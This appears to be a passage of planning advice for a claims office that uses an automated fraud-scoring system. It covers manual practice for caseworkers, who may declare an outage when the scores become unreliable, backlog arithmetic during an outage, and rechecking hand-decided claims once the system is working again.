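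Recording practice can also discourage people from doing it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists pilots' fear of being flagged by flight-data monitoring among the obstacles to manual flying. If the mistakes caseworkers make without the system count against them in appraisals, they will have the same reason to avoid difficult claims, so the office should keep practice results out of appraisals.

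The outage plan should name the person who can declare an outage. That person should be able to declare one even while the system still runs, if regular tests on known cases show that its scores have become unreliable. The plan should also specify the claims that staff will decide, the claims that can wait, and how many extra false alerts the office will accept.

A backlog can last much longer than the outage that caused it. If the ten caseworkers each handle 25 claims a day instead of 40, the team falls behind by 150 claims a day, or 750 in a five-day outage. If overtime then raises output to 10% above normal, clearing the backlog takes almost four working weeks. The office may decide to pay small claims unchecked so that its caseworkers can handle the large ones.

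Once the system is working properly again, the office can use it to recheck the claims that staff decided by hand and investigate any disagreements. This may catch some frauds before much money has gone out, and it shows how staff performed in a real outage that they had no time to prepare for.
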